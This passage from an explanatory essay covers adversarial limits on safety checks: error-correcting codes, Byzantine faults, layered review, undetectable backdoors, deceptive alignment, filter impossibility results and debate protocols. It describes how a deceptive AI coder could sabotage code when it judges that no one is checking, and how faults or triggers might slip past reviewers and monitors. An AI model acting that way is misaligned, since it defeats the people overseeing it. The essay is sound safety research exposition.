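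A cleverer code might do better. Shannon's limit for chance is exact, but nobody knows the exact limit for an opponent. At 10% flips, the best rate is between 0.278 and about 0.459. Gay, Jeronimo and Liu (2026) computed the upper bound in *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds*. It had been 0.461 since 1977. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced a proof by one of the company's models that lowered the upper bound for every fraction of flips. Weisstein, in *Binary Code*, records this as the first general improvement since 1977. Salmon (2026), in *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres*, then calculated the lowest upper bound that the method behind these results can give. At 12.5% chosen flips it is 0.350, still far above the guaranteed rate of 0.189, so closing the gap will take either better codes or a different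 method of proof.

Even at the ceiling, the sender would need about 2,180 bits instead of 1,883. An opponent who chooses which 10% of the bits to flip forces the sender to use at least 16% more bits, and 91% more if nobody can improve on the standard guarantee.

At 25%, random flips still allow a rate of 0.189, but an opponent reduces the possible rate to zero. This follows from the Plotkin bound. Among any 2*n* + 1 strings of *n* bits, at least two differ in fewer than half their places. An opponent can make it impossible for the receiver to tell those two apart by flipping half of the places where they differ, which is less than a quarter of the string. When blocks are long, any code with a positive rate has far more than 2*n* + 1 codewords, so it must contain such a pair.

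### What the opponent cannot see or compute

These results assume an opponent who knows the code, sees the whole transmission before choosing what to flip, and can carry out any computation, however long. The opponent's only limit is the number of flips. Weaker opponents are easier to defend against, and how much easier depends greatly on which advantage they lack.

Some opponents know the code and even the message, but have to choose the flips without seeing the transmitted string. Guruswami and Smith (2010), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, built practical codes that reach the full rate of 1 − H(*p*) against such an opponent. The sender makes some random choices while encoding, and the receiver does not need to know them in advance. Without those choices, the opponent could work out the transmitted string from the code and the message, and would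 be as dangerous as one who could see it. A modest amount of private randomness therefore removes the entire loss of rate that a deliberate attack would add, provided that the opponent has to choose the flips before seeing the effects of that randomness.

In 1994 the computer scientist Richard Lipton considered an opponent who sees the transmission but can carry out only a feasible amount of computation. In his approach, the sender and receiver share a secret random string. The sender uses it to shuffle the bits of the codeword and flip a random selection of them, and the receiver undoes both steps. The transmission looks like noise to the opponent, so the bits it chooses to flip correspond to random positions in the original codeword. An ordinary code for random noise therefore works again, at a rate close to 1 − H(*p*).

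This is mostly due to the secret the two parties share, rather than the limit on the opponent's computing power. Micali, Peikert and colleagues point out in *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise* that schemes of this kind also defeat an opponent with unlimited computing power, if the secret is long enough. In the simplest version, randomly shuffling 1,000 bits uses about 8,500 secret bits, the random flips use another 1,000, and every transmission needs fresh ones. If the opponent's computing power is limited, the two parties don't need to share such long secrets, because they can stretch a short key into a long string that merely looks random.

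Micali and colleagues' 2005 scheme depends on that limit. The sender numbers each message and adds a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce, then encodes the message, number and signature together. The receiver uses list decoding to produce a short list of candidates that includes the true message, then discards every candidate without a valid signature. An opponent might have caused an old message with a valid signature to appear on the list, so the receiver keeps the candidate with the highest number. The scheme works for any fraction of flips below one half, twice the usual limit of one quarter.

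The scheme works even if the opponent knows everything the receiver knows and has more computing power, as long as it cannot forge a signature. Micali and colleagues also prove that every part of the scheme is necessary. If the sender has no secret key, or neither party keeps track of earlier messages, an opponent that can flip more than a quarter of the bits can again cause errors. The same is true if the opponent has unlimited computing power, because it can try every allowed set of flips and find one that will mislead the receiver.

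Shaltiel and Silbak (2023), in *Explicit Codes for Poly-Size Circuits and Functions that are Hard to Sample*, construct codes that need no keys. They fix a bound on the opponent's computation in advance and assume, much as cryptographers do, that certain problems are hard. For any fraction *p* of flipped bits below a quarter, their codes reach the full rate of 1 − H(*p*). But the sender and receiver have to do more computation than the opponent can, and nobody knows whether codes exist that avoid this. Guruswami and Smith show that keys are necessary above a quarter. Without them, even an opponent who handles the transmission one bit at a time, with no memory of earlier bits, can prevent reliable decoding.

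| Who picks the flips | Keys or shared secrets | Best rate at 10% flips | Share of flips that rules out any positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | None | 0.531 | 50% |
| An opponent who cannot see the transmission | None | 0.531 | 50% |
| An opponent who sees it but has limited computing power | None | 0.531 | Above 25% |
| The same opponent | The sender signs messages | 0.531 | 50% |
| An opponent who sees it and has unlimited computing power | None | Between 0.278 and 0.459 | 25% |
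| The same opponent | A long shared secret | 0.531 | 50% |

(The rate for signed messages combines the scheme of Micali and colleagues with codes by Guruswami and Smith, which again fix the opponent's computing power in advance.)

This is the clearest known case in which the defence needed depends on the adversary's capability. The dependence is abrupt. At 30% flips, a signature scheme holds against a weak opponent and against one a thousand times stronger if neither can forge signatures, but it fails completely against an opponent who can. Having a secret also helps the defender greatly. With a signing key, the receiver can be weaker than the opponent, while the known schemes without keys require the defenders to be stronger.

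### Crashed machines and lying machines

A bank might keep the same records on several computers so that it can carry on when one fails. The computers have to agree on every change. A crashed machine just stops answering, but one that gives false answers can do more damage, because it can send different answers to different machines. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), which describes generals besieging a city, some of them traitors.

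Three generals cannot reliably coordinate if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then compare notes. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second reports that the order was "retreat". If the second lieutenant is the traitor, the first should attack, as the loyal commander ordered. But perhaps the commander is the traitor and sent each lieutenant a different order. The second lieutenant will then retreat for the same reason that the first attacks, so the two loyal lieutenants disagree. The first lieutenant hears the same words in both cases and so cannot choose correctly in both.

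Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, worked out how many machines a network needs to reach agreement when messages may be late for a while but eventually start arriving on time. Tolerating *f* crashed machines takes 2*f* + 1 machines in all, and tolerating *f* machines that send false messages takes 3*f* + 1.

The numbers come from counting. With *n* machines, of which *f* may never answer, the system has to be able to act once *n* − *f* have replied. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* machines. If machines can only crash, one shared machine is enough to carry an earlier decision into a later one, so *n* − 2*f* must be at least 1. If machines can send false replies, up to *f* of the shared machines may do so, and at least one more is needed that replies correctly, so *n* − 2*f* must be at least *f* + 1.

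A system that has to survive one faulty machine therefore needs three machines if the fault is a crash and four if the faulty machine sends false messages. For ten faulty machines, the numbers are 21 and 31. This increase is small compared with some of those for noisy messages. Lamport and colleagues found that if every message arrives by a known deadline, unforgeable signatures remove the need for 3*f* + 1 machines, since the second lieutenant can no longer misreport a signed order. Under the looser timing assumptions of Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 3*f* + 1 remains the minimum even with signatures.

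The proofs about "lying" components hold whether or not there is a motive. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll et al., 2003) describes ordinary hardware faults that have the same effect as lying. A damaged component may put out a voltage about halfway between the levels for 0 and 1. One receiver reads it as 0 and another as 1, and each then accurately passes on its reading. An engineer who assumes nobody would want to sabotage the machines, and so allows only for crashes, may therefore install too few of them.

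All of these formulas take *f* as given. They can't be used to judge whether more than *f* machines might fail at once, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use a committee of AI systems in the same way. Thirty-one separately built machines may well have no more than ten faults at a given moment, but if the committee is thirty-one copies of one model, a question that misleads one copy may mislead them all.

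### Layered defences

The same difficulty affects safety measures arranged in layers. Suppose that every code change has to pass automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reader, and that each misses 1% of faults. If the misses are independent, the share of faults that gets past all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million.

Independence is a strong assumption even when nobody is attacking. If three layers each miss 1% of faults, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from zero to 1%. It would be 1% if they all missed exactly the same faults, and the second and third layers would then add nothing. If one fault in 10,000 gets past every layer, perhaps because it arises only on a rare date that nobody thought to test, the combined share is about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the one in a million found by multiplying the three rates, although each layer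 still misses 1%. Developers are unlikely to discover this by sampling. To be 95% confident that the combined rate is as low as one in a million, they would have to run about three million faults past all three layers without one getting through.

The product of the layers' miss rates is almost irrelevant when a system can search for faults that get through. If there are a billion different faults that it could write, and the layers are independent, about 1,000 of those faults get past all three. A careless programmer will hardly ever write one of them, but a system that can find one can use it every time and succeed close to 100% of the time. Adding layers reduces the expected number of such faults to ten with four layers and one tenth with five, but a real program has far more than a billion possible faults.

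An adversary's success depends on whether any fault gets past every layer and how hard that fault is to find. The calculation that produced "one in a million" includes neither. A developer who wants layers that withstand a deliberate search should therefore care less about how many there are than about how differently they work. A second AI reviewer trained on the same examples as the first may catch many random faults but miss nearly every fault an attacker chose to get past the first.

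### Where to spend on protection

The best way to spend a defender's budget can also depend on whether the threat is chance or an opponent. *Nature plays with dice – terrorists do not* (Golany and colleagues, 2009) addresses this problem. A defender facing chance should spend wherever the money reduces the expected loss most, but one facing an opponent who will look for the most damaging target should reduce the largest possible loss.

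Suppose that there are two sites. A strike on site A would cost 100, and a strike on site B would cost 80. Exactly one of them will suffer a strike, and if it happens by chance the probabilities are 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. The defender has 40 units of protection, each of which reduces the loss at one site by 1. A unit spent on A saves 0.3 on average and a unit spent on B saves 0.7, so against chance all 40 should go to B. The expected loss is then

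0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58.

An opponent who sees this arrangement will strike A and cause a loss of 100. If the defender instead spends 30 units on A and 10 on B, a strike on either site causes a loss of 70. This division has the lowest worst-case loss, because moving even one unit would raise the loss at the site that gives it up to 71. But the expected loss from chance faults is now also 70, so if there is no opponent, the defender is worse off by 12 than under the earlier arrangement.

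Whether the insurance is worth buying depends on how likely the opponent is. Let *q* be the probability that an opponent picks the site. The expected loss with everything on B is

58(1 − *q*) + 100*q* = 58 + 42*q*,

compared with 70 for the split. The two are equal when *q* = 12/42, or about 29%. Below that figure the defender should put everything on B, and above it the 30–10 split is best. Intermediate divisions are never better than both, because each unit moved from B to A, up to the thirtieth, changes the expected loss by the same amount.

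So the possibility of an opponent can determine how a defender should spend the budget even when there probably isn't one. In this example the threshold is a 29% probability of an opponent, and it would be only 17% if chance faults hit the two sites with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. These figures don't carry over to AI, where nobody has a reliable estimate of *q* or a complete list of sites. But the example does count against the common argument that developers should plan for accidents because deliberate subversion is improbable. That depends too on how much the plan for accidents would lose if subversion did occur.

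### Between chance and an opponent

Most of an AI system's failures probably fall somewhere between random noise and the attacks of an opponent who knows everything. Even honest mistakes are not very independent, since a code-writing model that misunderstands a function tends to misuse it wherever it appears. Guruswami and Smith note that some error-correcting codes that reach Shannon's limit against independent bit flips fail badly when the flips come in long runs. They propose designing codes to handle every source of errors that does only simple computation, reasoning that natural processes may be erratic but do not compute much. That standard is sensible for a telephone line but less obviously suitable for a code-writing model, whose mistakes come from an enormous computation on the same program the reviewer will read.

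In *Interactive Coding with Unbounded Noise*, Fargion and Gelles (2024) study two parties who compute something together over a line with no fixed limit on the amount of noise, which may even exceed the length of their conversation. No scheme works against the worst noise of this kind. To find one that works against a weaker opponent, who must choose the errors without seeing the conversation, Fargion and Gelles introduce an intermediate kind of noise. The opponent picks the places to corrupt, but chance decides whether each corruption flips a bit or erases it.

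Training a code writer on a reviewer's approval may produce a similar mixture. It favours faults where the reviewer is weakest, as an opponent would, but it does not favour the most damaging faults unless something else in the reward does. If that is right, a developer can reasonably use averages to estimate how much harm a fault will do if it gets through, but not how many faults will get through. The reviewer then has to meet a standard close to the one needed against an opponent, while the budget for limiting damage can be based on the expected loss.

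A system engaged in deliberate subversion would choose both where to do damage and what damage to do. As in the theory of error-correcting codes, how close it comes to the worst case depends on what it can see before it acts, what it can compute, and what the defender has kept secret. When the same model writes and reviews software, as at OpenAI, the reviewer has no obvious advantage in computing power, the advantage that Shaltiel and Silbak's keyless codes relied on. The developer can still use secrets, such as a random choice of which changes a human engineer will read. This is much like the sender's random choices in Guruswami and Smith's codes, and like them it protects only against a system that must commit to its attack before it can learn what was chosen.

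## Proofs that hidden behaviour can escape detection

A developer who examines a finished AI model may not know everything it contains, because its maker may have hidden something in it. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, called triggers. For example, an AI code reviewer with a backdoor might judge code changes properly but always approve those containing one odd phrase.

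*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can backdoor certain models in a way that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for a restricted class of deep networks, no test can reliably tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with unlimited computation. Both results are about people who tamper with models, and how much they matter for AI systems that hide things of their own accord depends on how similar the two cases are.

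### Deceptive models as backdoored models

A model might behave well in training and badly later even if nobody planted that behaviour. In *deceptive alignment*, a model reasons about how it is judged in training, performs well while it seems to be in training, and behaves differently once it finds clues that training is over. For example, a deceptive model that writes code might produce sound code whenever a review seems likely, and sabotage the code when it sees evidence that nobody will check it.

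*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares a deceptive model to a backdoored one. The model the developer wanted corresponds to the original model, the deceptive model to the backdoored version, and the clue it responds to corresponds to the trigger. In each case the two models behave almost identically on ordinary inputs, so ordinary tests reveal very little about which one the developer has.

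Backdoors are an imperfect analogy for deceptive alignment because an attacker inserts a backdoor, whereas ordinary training would produce a deceptive model. ARC's theory treats training as if it were an attacker, which Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, calls a worst-case assumption about the training process. A defence that could beat every attacker would also work on whatever training produced. But an attacker with no restrictions always wins, so a useful theory has to restrict the attacker, and training may not satisfy those restrictions.

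### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theory of backdoor defence as a game. The defender receives a model and one input, and has to say whether that input is the trigger. It does not have to say whether the model has a backdoor. This suits AI systems in use, since a developer can monitor each input and block or replace the model's answer.

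Before the game starts, the players agree on a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all neural networks of a given size.

1. The attacker chooses an original function *f* from the class, and the distribution that inputs come from.
2. Chance draws the trigger *t* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function *g* from the class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but it may differ from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
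4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with an ordinary random input or *g* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and must say which pair it has.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. In keeping with Kerckhoffs's rule, the attacker knows the defender's method.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would be hopeless. The attacker could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which it was. The trigger must also be chosen after *f*. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already behaved oddly on the trigger and produce *g* by removing the oddity. The defender would then be looking for odd behaviour that was in *f* and not in *g*.

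### What unlimited computation can achieve

Christiano and colleagues first suppose that the defender can carry out any computation, however long. The outcome then depends on ε and on the *VC dimension* of the class, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

Rules that approve a code change if it is shorter than some limit have a VC dimension of 1. Depending on the limit, such a rule can approve or reject any single change, but for two changes of different lengths, no such rule approves the longer and rejects the shorter. Rules with both a minimum and a maximum length have a VC dimension of 2. ARC puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly the number of its parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

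If the VC dimension is *d*, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is 100% minus an amount proportional to *d*ε, but never less than the 50% that guessing achieves. The defender can therefore win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/*d*. For a network with 10 billion parameters, 1/*d* is about 10<sup>−10</sup>. If the altered network differs from the original on one input in 10 trillion (ε = 10<sup>−13</sup>), the defender wins about 98% of the time or more, using the constants in the paper's proof sketch. If it differs on one input in 100 million, no method guarantees better than a coin toss. The rarer misbehaviour is easier to catch because a function has to be very strange to make an exception for so few inputs.

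The winning defence uses the suspect network only as a source of examples. The defender trains a new predictor on a random sample of the network's answers, then runs it on the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with new samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the result differs from the suspect network's answer.

The samples have to be large enough to learn from, but small enough that most of them miss every input on which the two networks differ. With ε = 10<sup>−13</sup>, a sample of 2 trillion answers has at most a

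2 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 10<sup>−13</sup> = 20%

chance of including such an input. A good enough learning method then errs on a new input at most *d*/(2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 0.5% of the time. The vote takes care of the 20%, since a minority of spoiled samples cannot outvote the rest. If ε were much larger than 1/*d*, no sample size would meet both requirements.

ARC argues that a deceptive model would probably satisfy the condition on ε. If the developer trained the same network on 100 billion examples and it misbehaved on one input in 100 million, it would misbehave about 1,000 times during training, and training would presumably remove the behaviour. But this assumes that whatever scores the model's behaviour can recognise the misbehaviour, and a code reviewer with blind spots might not.

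Even when ε is small enough, ARC doubts that retraining and voting would work on deceptive models. The method works because a small sample will probably miss a randomly chosen trigger, but a deceptive model would reason carefully about its situation to choose when to misbehave. Retraining may also produce another deceptive model, since a similar process produced the first one. Other ways of finding a more "normal" version of the model have the same problem if deception comes from a general habit of pursuing goals, which training may favour because it is simple and widely useful. The result is therefore better treated as a statement about the game than as a defence against deception, at least for now. The exact method also takes exponential time, so any practical version would be an approximation.

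### Looking at how the answer came about

For some simple functions, the defender can win without retraining. A decision tree checks one bit of its input at a time, follows a branch after each check, and gives an answer at the end of the path. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, each tree has at most a million endpoints, and the altered tree differs from the original on at most one input in 2<sup>80</sup>.

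A path with *k* questions fixes *k* bits, so a fraction 2<sup>−*k*</sup> of all inputs follow it. If the trigger passes through *a* questions in the original tree and *b* in the altered one, the trees disagree on every input that shares those bits, which is at least a fraction 2<sup>−(*a*+*b*)</sup>. So *a* + *b* is at least 80, and one of the two paths has at least 40 questions. It is very unlikely to be the path in the original tree, because a random input has at most about a

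10<sup>6</sup> × 2<sup>−40</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup>

chance of following so long a path there. The defender only has to count the questions and raise the alarm at 40.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. They think such defences might carry over to deceptive models better than retraining does. If a defender could recognise the mechanism by which a model concludes that training is over, it would not matter much how the mechanism arose. But they have few examples of such defences, and neural networks have no obvious equivalent of a long path. Even with simple logical formulas, an attacker can write an altered version in which every component receives ordinary-looking inputs when the trigger is present.

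### What limited computation cannot achieve

Real defenders have limited time. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a defender limited to polynomial time does barely better than guessing when the class of functions is expressive enough. The class in their proof is about as expressive as neural networks.

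In this proof, the altered function differs from the original only on the trigger. A defender with unlimited computation would almost certainly win against such a small alteration. The function's description contains the evidence the defender needs, but extracting it would take far too long.

ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the functions in the proof. It considers it much more plausible that a trained network could hide its behaviour in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to understand how most networks work. This worry is reasonable but weaker than the theorem, because researchers may get better at understanding networks, while no efficient method can defeat the attacker in the proof if the cryptographic assumptions hold.

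ARC suggests that the defender could get around this result by using information about how the model was made. The attacker in the proof relies on a secret, and a defender who knew it could easily recognise the trigger. A developer who trains a model has the training data and can save copies of the model during training. Hilton suggests monitoring both for the point at which the hidden behaviour appears. ARC proposes studying games in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation, but it has not proved that such a record would be enough. A full record of training may also be too large and obscure to interpret.

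*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on the training examples cannot make a model respond to triggers if the rule that separates them from other inputs is too hard for the defender to learn. If training on the attacker's labels produces a model that responds to the right triggers, the training procedure has learnt that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too.

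Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of rule that depended on a secret, one easy to learn and one hard. The attacker's and defender's success rose together with more examples when the rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when it was hard. This is encouraging because an attacker restricted to labels resembles ordinary training more closely than one who can write the function directly. But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which a developer who suspects a model of deception usually doesn't have. Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem.

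### Filters that are faster than the model

Many developers place a filter in front of a model to block harmful prompts. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, for some models, no filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to set, but solving one takes at least as much computation as the setter chooses. The filter's designer may test prompts on the model beforehand, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings.

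This is unusually direct evidence about the capability gap, because the theorem measures the gap in running time and assumes that the model has more time than the filter. That assumption is realistic. A developer with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead, and an untrustworthy filter would need a safety measure of its own. If the model and a malicious user share a secret, Ball and colleagues can drop the condition about speed and every polynomial-time filter fails, so a secret can replace an advantage in computation, as it can with noisy messages.

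The theorem about prompts does not cover OpenAI's code reviewer, which checks code after the model has written it. Ball and colleagues have another theorem about filters on a model's output, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They prove that for any model, there is a second model and some standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful and no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. However, they were free to choose the standard of harm for the proof, and they chose one that is extremely hard to apply. The theorem therefore does not show that a reviewer must miss a particular harm the developer has in mind, such as code that sends passwords to a stranger.

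Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot make AI safe with external filters, and that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. These conclusions go further than their theorems, which establish only that some models defeat such filters. They concede that their models may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones in the past. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum network that seemed purely theoretical until thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. The example is a good reason to take the theorems seriously, but one theft is not enough to establish how often contrived weaknesses become real.

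### Testing every possible program

An older kind of impossibility proof does not depend on cryptography. Suppose a test could decide, for every program, whether running it would harm people. We could then write a program that runs a calculation and harms people if the calculation ever finishes. To judge this program, the test would have to determine whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can do this for every calculation. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) infers that no general test for containment exists, and that total containment of a superintelligent system is impossible.

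The first conclusion is correct, but the second needs further argument. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that developers want to check particular systems, not every possible program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply, arguing that a superintelligent system would have to be able to run any program on data as complicated as the world, so methods for restricted kinds of program would not help. CSER answers that developers could build a system that does not run arbitrary programs, although such a system might still be hard to predict in practice.

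CSER is right about the logic, but its suggestion is awkward for coding agents, whose job is to write and run new programs. A time limit is a more natural restriction for them. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrarily modified agent will ever become unsafe, but that a randomised check over a fixed number of steps is possible in polynomial time. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, note that an ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, so in principle one could test it on every input. For the one-kilobyte input in MIRI's example, that would take 2<sup>8000</sup> tests, which is infeasible. Melo and colleagues prefer to build systems from parts with proven properties, or to have a judge replace any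 bad output, which requires somebody to define what counts as bad.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines how much work a safety check needs when programs have a time limit. One can always run a program in isolation until the limit and see what it does. A checker that only reads the code cannot always answer much sooner and always be right. A program could run the checker on its own code, then behave badly if the verdict is "safe" and do nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". Any verdict the checker reaches well before the time limit would then be wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore spend about as long on some programs as it would take to run them.

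A developer can avoid this problem by having the reviewer reject any change it cannot verify, though the reviewer will then reject some good changes too. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to cause it, and seldom from typical ones. But random programs are a poor guide to what a capable code writer would produce, just as random faults are a poor guide to sabotage.

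### Capability and position

These proofs do not establish a level of intelligence at which safety measures fail. In the theorem about prompt filters, the model needs more computing time than the filter. In ARC's cryptographic result, the attacker needs no such advantage. Both attacker and defender run in polynomial time, and the attacker succeeds because it builds the function and keeps a secret. Giving the defender a thousand times more computing power would not change that result. In Pérez-Acle's argument, the program needs only a copy of the checker and enough time to run it.

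An AI system in ordinary training does not write its own parameters, so it is not in the position of ARC's attacker. It would come closer if developers let it write the training code or choose the training data for its successor. The developer's records of how the successor was made would then be less reassuring, because the system might have produced some of them. A capable model given that job could therefore be a greater risk than an equally capable one that only answers questions.

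The proofs also do not establish how often training produces hidden behaviour, or how hard that behaviour is to find. One bad function is enough to prove that no defence works for a whole class, even if training would almost never produce that function. The proofs also do not rule out weak checkers succeeding when a stronger party has to answer their questions, as some other theorems allow. To learn how well a detection method works on trained networks, researchers have to test it on networks in which they know what is hidden. Even then, behaviour may be hidden differently in a network that training made deceptive than in one that researchers altered on purpose.

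## Proofs that a weak checker can hold a stronger party to account

The filters in Ball and colleagues' theorems fail partly because they have to judge their inputs without help. A checker can do much better on some problems, either because checking an answer takes far less work than finding it or because the checker can ask questions that a dishonest party can't answer convincingly. Mathematicians have proved that in these cases a weak checker will catch a false answer almost every time, however capable the party that gave it.

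### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B directly takes about a billion multiplications, because each of the million entries in the product needs a thousand. Suppose a developer gives this job to a powerful machine it does not trust and gets back a matrix C. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check whether C equals AB without redoing the work.

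1. Toss a coin 1,000 times to make a column *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by *r*, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by *r*.
4. Accept C if the two final columns are the same.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes about a million multiplications, so one check takes about three million. A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, then AB − C has at least one entry that is not zero, say a 5 in the third row and eighth column. The two final columns agree in their third place only if a certain sum is zero, and changing the eighth coin from 0 to 1 changes that sum by 5. So whatever the other 999 coins show, at most one of the two results for the eighth coin lets the error through. The check therefore misses a wrong answer at most half the time. Twenty checks with fresh coins take about 60 million multiplications and miss it with probability at most

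2<sup>−20</sup> = 1/1,048,576,

which is less than one in a million. Another twenty checks bring this below one in a trillion.

The bound covers every wrong matrix, including one that a superhuman opponent chose with full knowledge of the method. Each extra check takes the same amount of computation and halves the chance of a miss, much as each extra bit of key doubles the work of breaking a cipher. But the opponent must not know the coin tosses in advance. If it knew all twenty columns, it could construct an error that every check would miss, because twenty equations are far too few to determine a thousand numbers.

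### Questioning a prover of unlimited power

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs*, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker that a claim is true. The checker can toss coins but has only polynomial time. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of any true claim, and no prover may have more than a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

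A colour-blind checker can use this idea to test whether two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The checker shows the prover both balls, hides them, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. A prover who sees colours can always tell whether differently coloured balls were swapped. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly in all of twenty rounds is less than one in a million.

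The same approach works for sums too large for anyone to compute. Suppose a formula depends on 100 switches and gives 0 or 1 for each setting, and a prover claims that exactly K of the 2<sup>100</sup> settings give 1. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check such claims. The checker first rewrites the formula as a polynomial, which also has a value when a switch is set to a number other than 0 or 1, such as 7. The prover leaves the first switch open, adds up the polynomial over all 0-or-1 settings of the other 99, and sends the result as a short polynomial in one variable. Its values at 0 and 1 must add up to K, so a prover who claims a false K can pass this check only by sending a false polynomial.

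The checker then picks a random number, sets the first switch to it, and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value there. That is a new claim about 99 switches. If the polynomials have degree at most 3, a false one agrees with the true one in at most three places, so the prover almost certainly has another false claim to defend. After 100 rounds every switch has a number, and the checker works out the formula once for itself. If the random numbers come from a range of about 2<sup>128</sup>, with arithmetic modulo a prime of that size, a false claim survives with probability at most

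100 × 3 / 2<sup>128</sup>,

which is less than 10<sup>−36</sup>.

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, a result known as IP = PSPACE. These questions include which player can force a win in a game of limited length, even when there are far too many possible games to check one by one. An honest prover needs great computing power to answer the checker's questions, but being cleverer does not help a dishonest prover.

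These theorems require a claim with an exact mathematical form, so they don't cover whether a code change serves the interests of the company that ordered it. The checker also has to be able to carry out the last step alone.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed replacing the single prover with two competing AI systems, and the checker's calculation with a person's judgement. One system defends an answer, the other attacks it, and the person decides which system won. The developer trains both systems on these verdicts. Irving and colleagues proved that if both systems play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle the same class of questions that Shamir's theorem covers.

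*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to code review. One system writes a large pull request, and a second reviews it and objects that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function through that input. The reviewer questions one step, a call to a library, and the writer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the working product uses a different version. A person can then look up the version and settle the dispute without understanding the rest of the pull request.

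Debate saves the checker work because each exchange narrows the dispute. If the debaters disagree about a calculation of a trillion steps, they can split it in half, find which half they disagree about, and split again. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single step, because 2<sup>40</sup> is slightly more than a trillion.

This only works if the honest side can tell which half contains the mistake. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that debaters in experiments sometimes produced arguments whose flaw neither side could locate. Barnes illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into four parts, and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know the claim is false because they can quickly test whether a number is prime. But to find the part that contains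 the factor, the honest debater would have to factor the number, a problem so hard that RSA encryption relies on its difficulty. An honest debater who guesses has a one in four chance of choosing correctly each time, and less than a one in a million chance of doing so ten times in a row.

This is a serious objection because the dishonest debater cannot find the flaw either, so it needs no advantage in ability. One remedy, *doubly-efficient debate*, guarantees that an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, but the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge. For a pull request, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works.

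### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate is the more recent remedy. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator only has to say how likely each one is. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The prover earns more the further off the estimate was, and loses if it gets the direction wrong.

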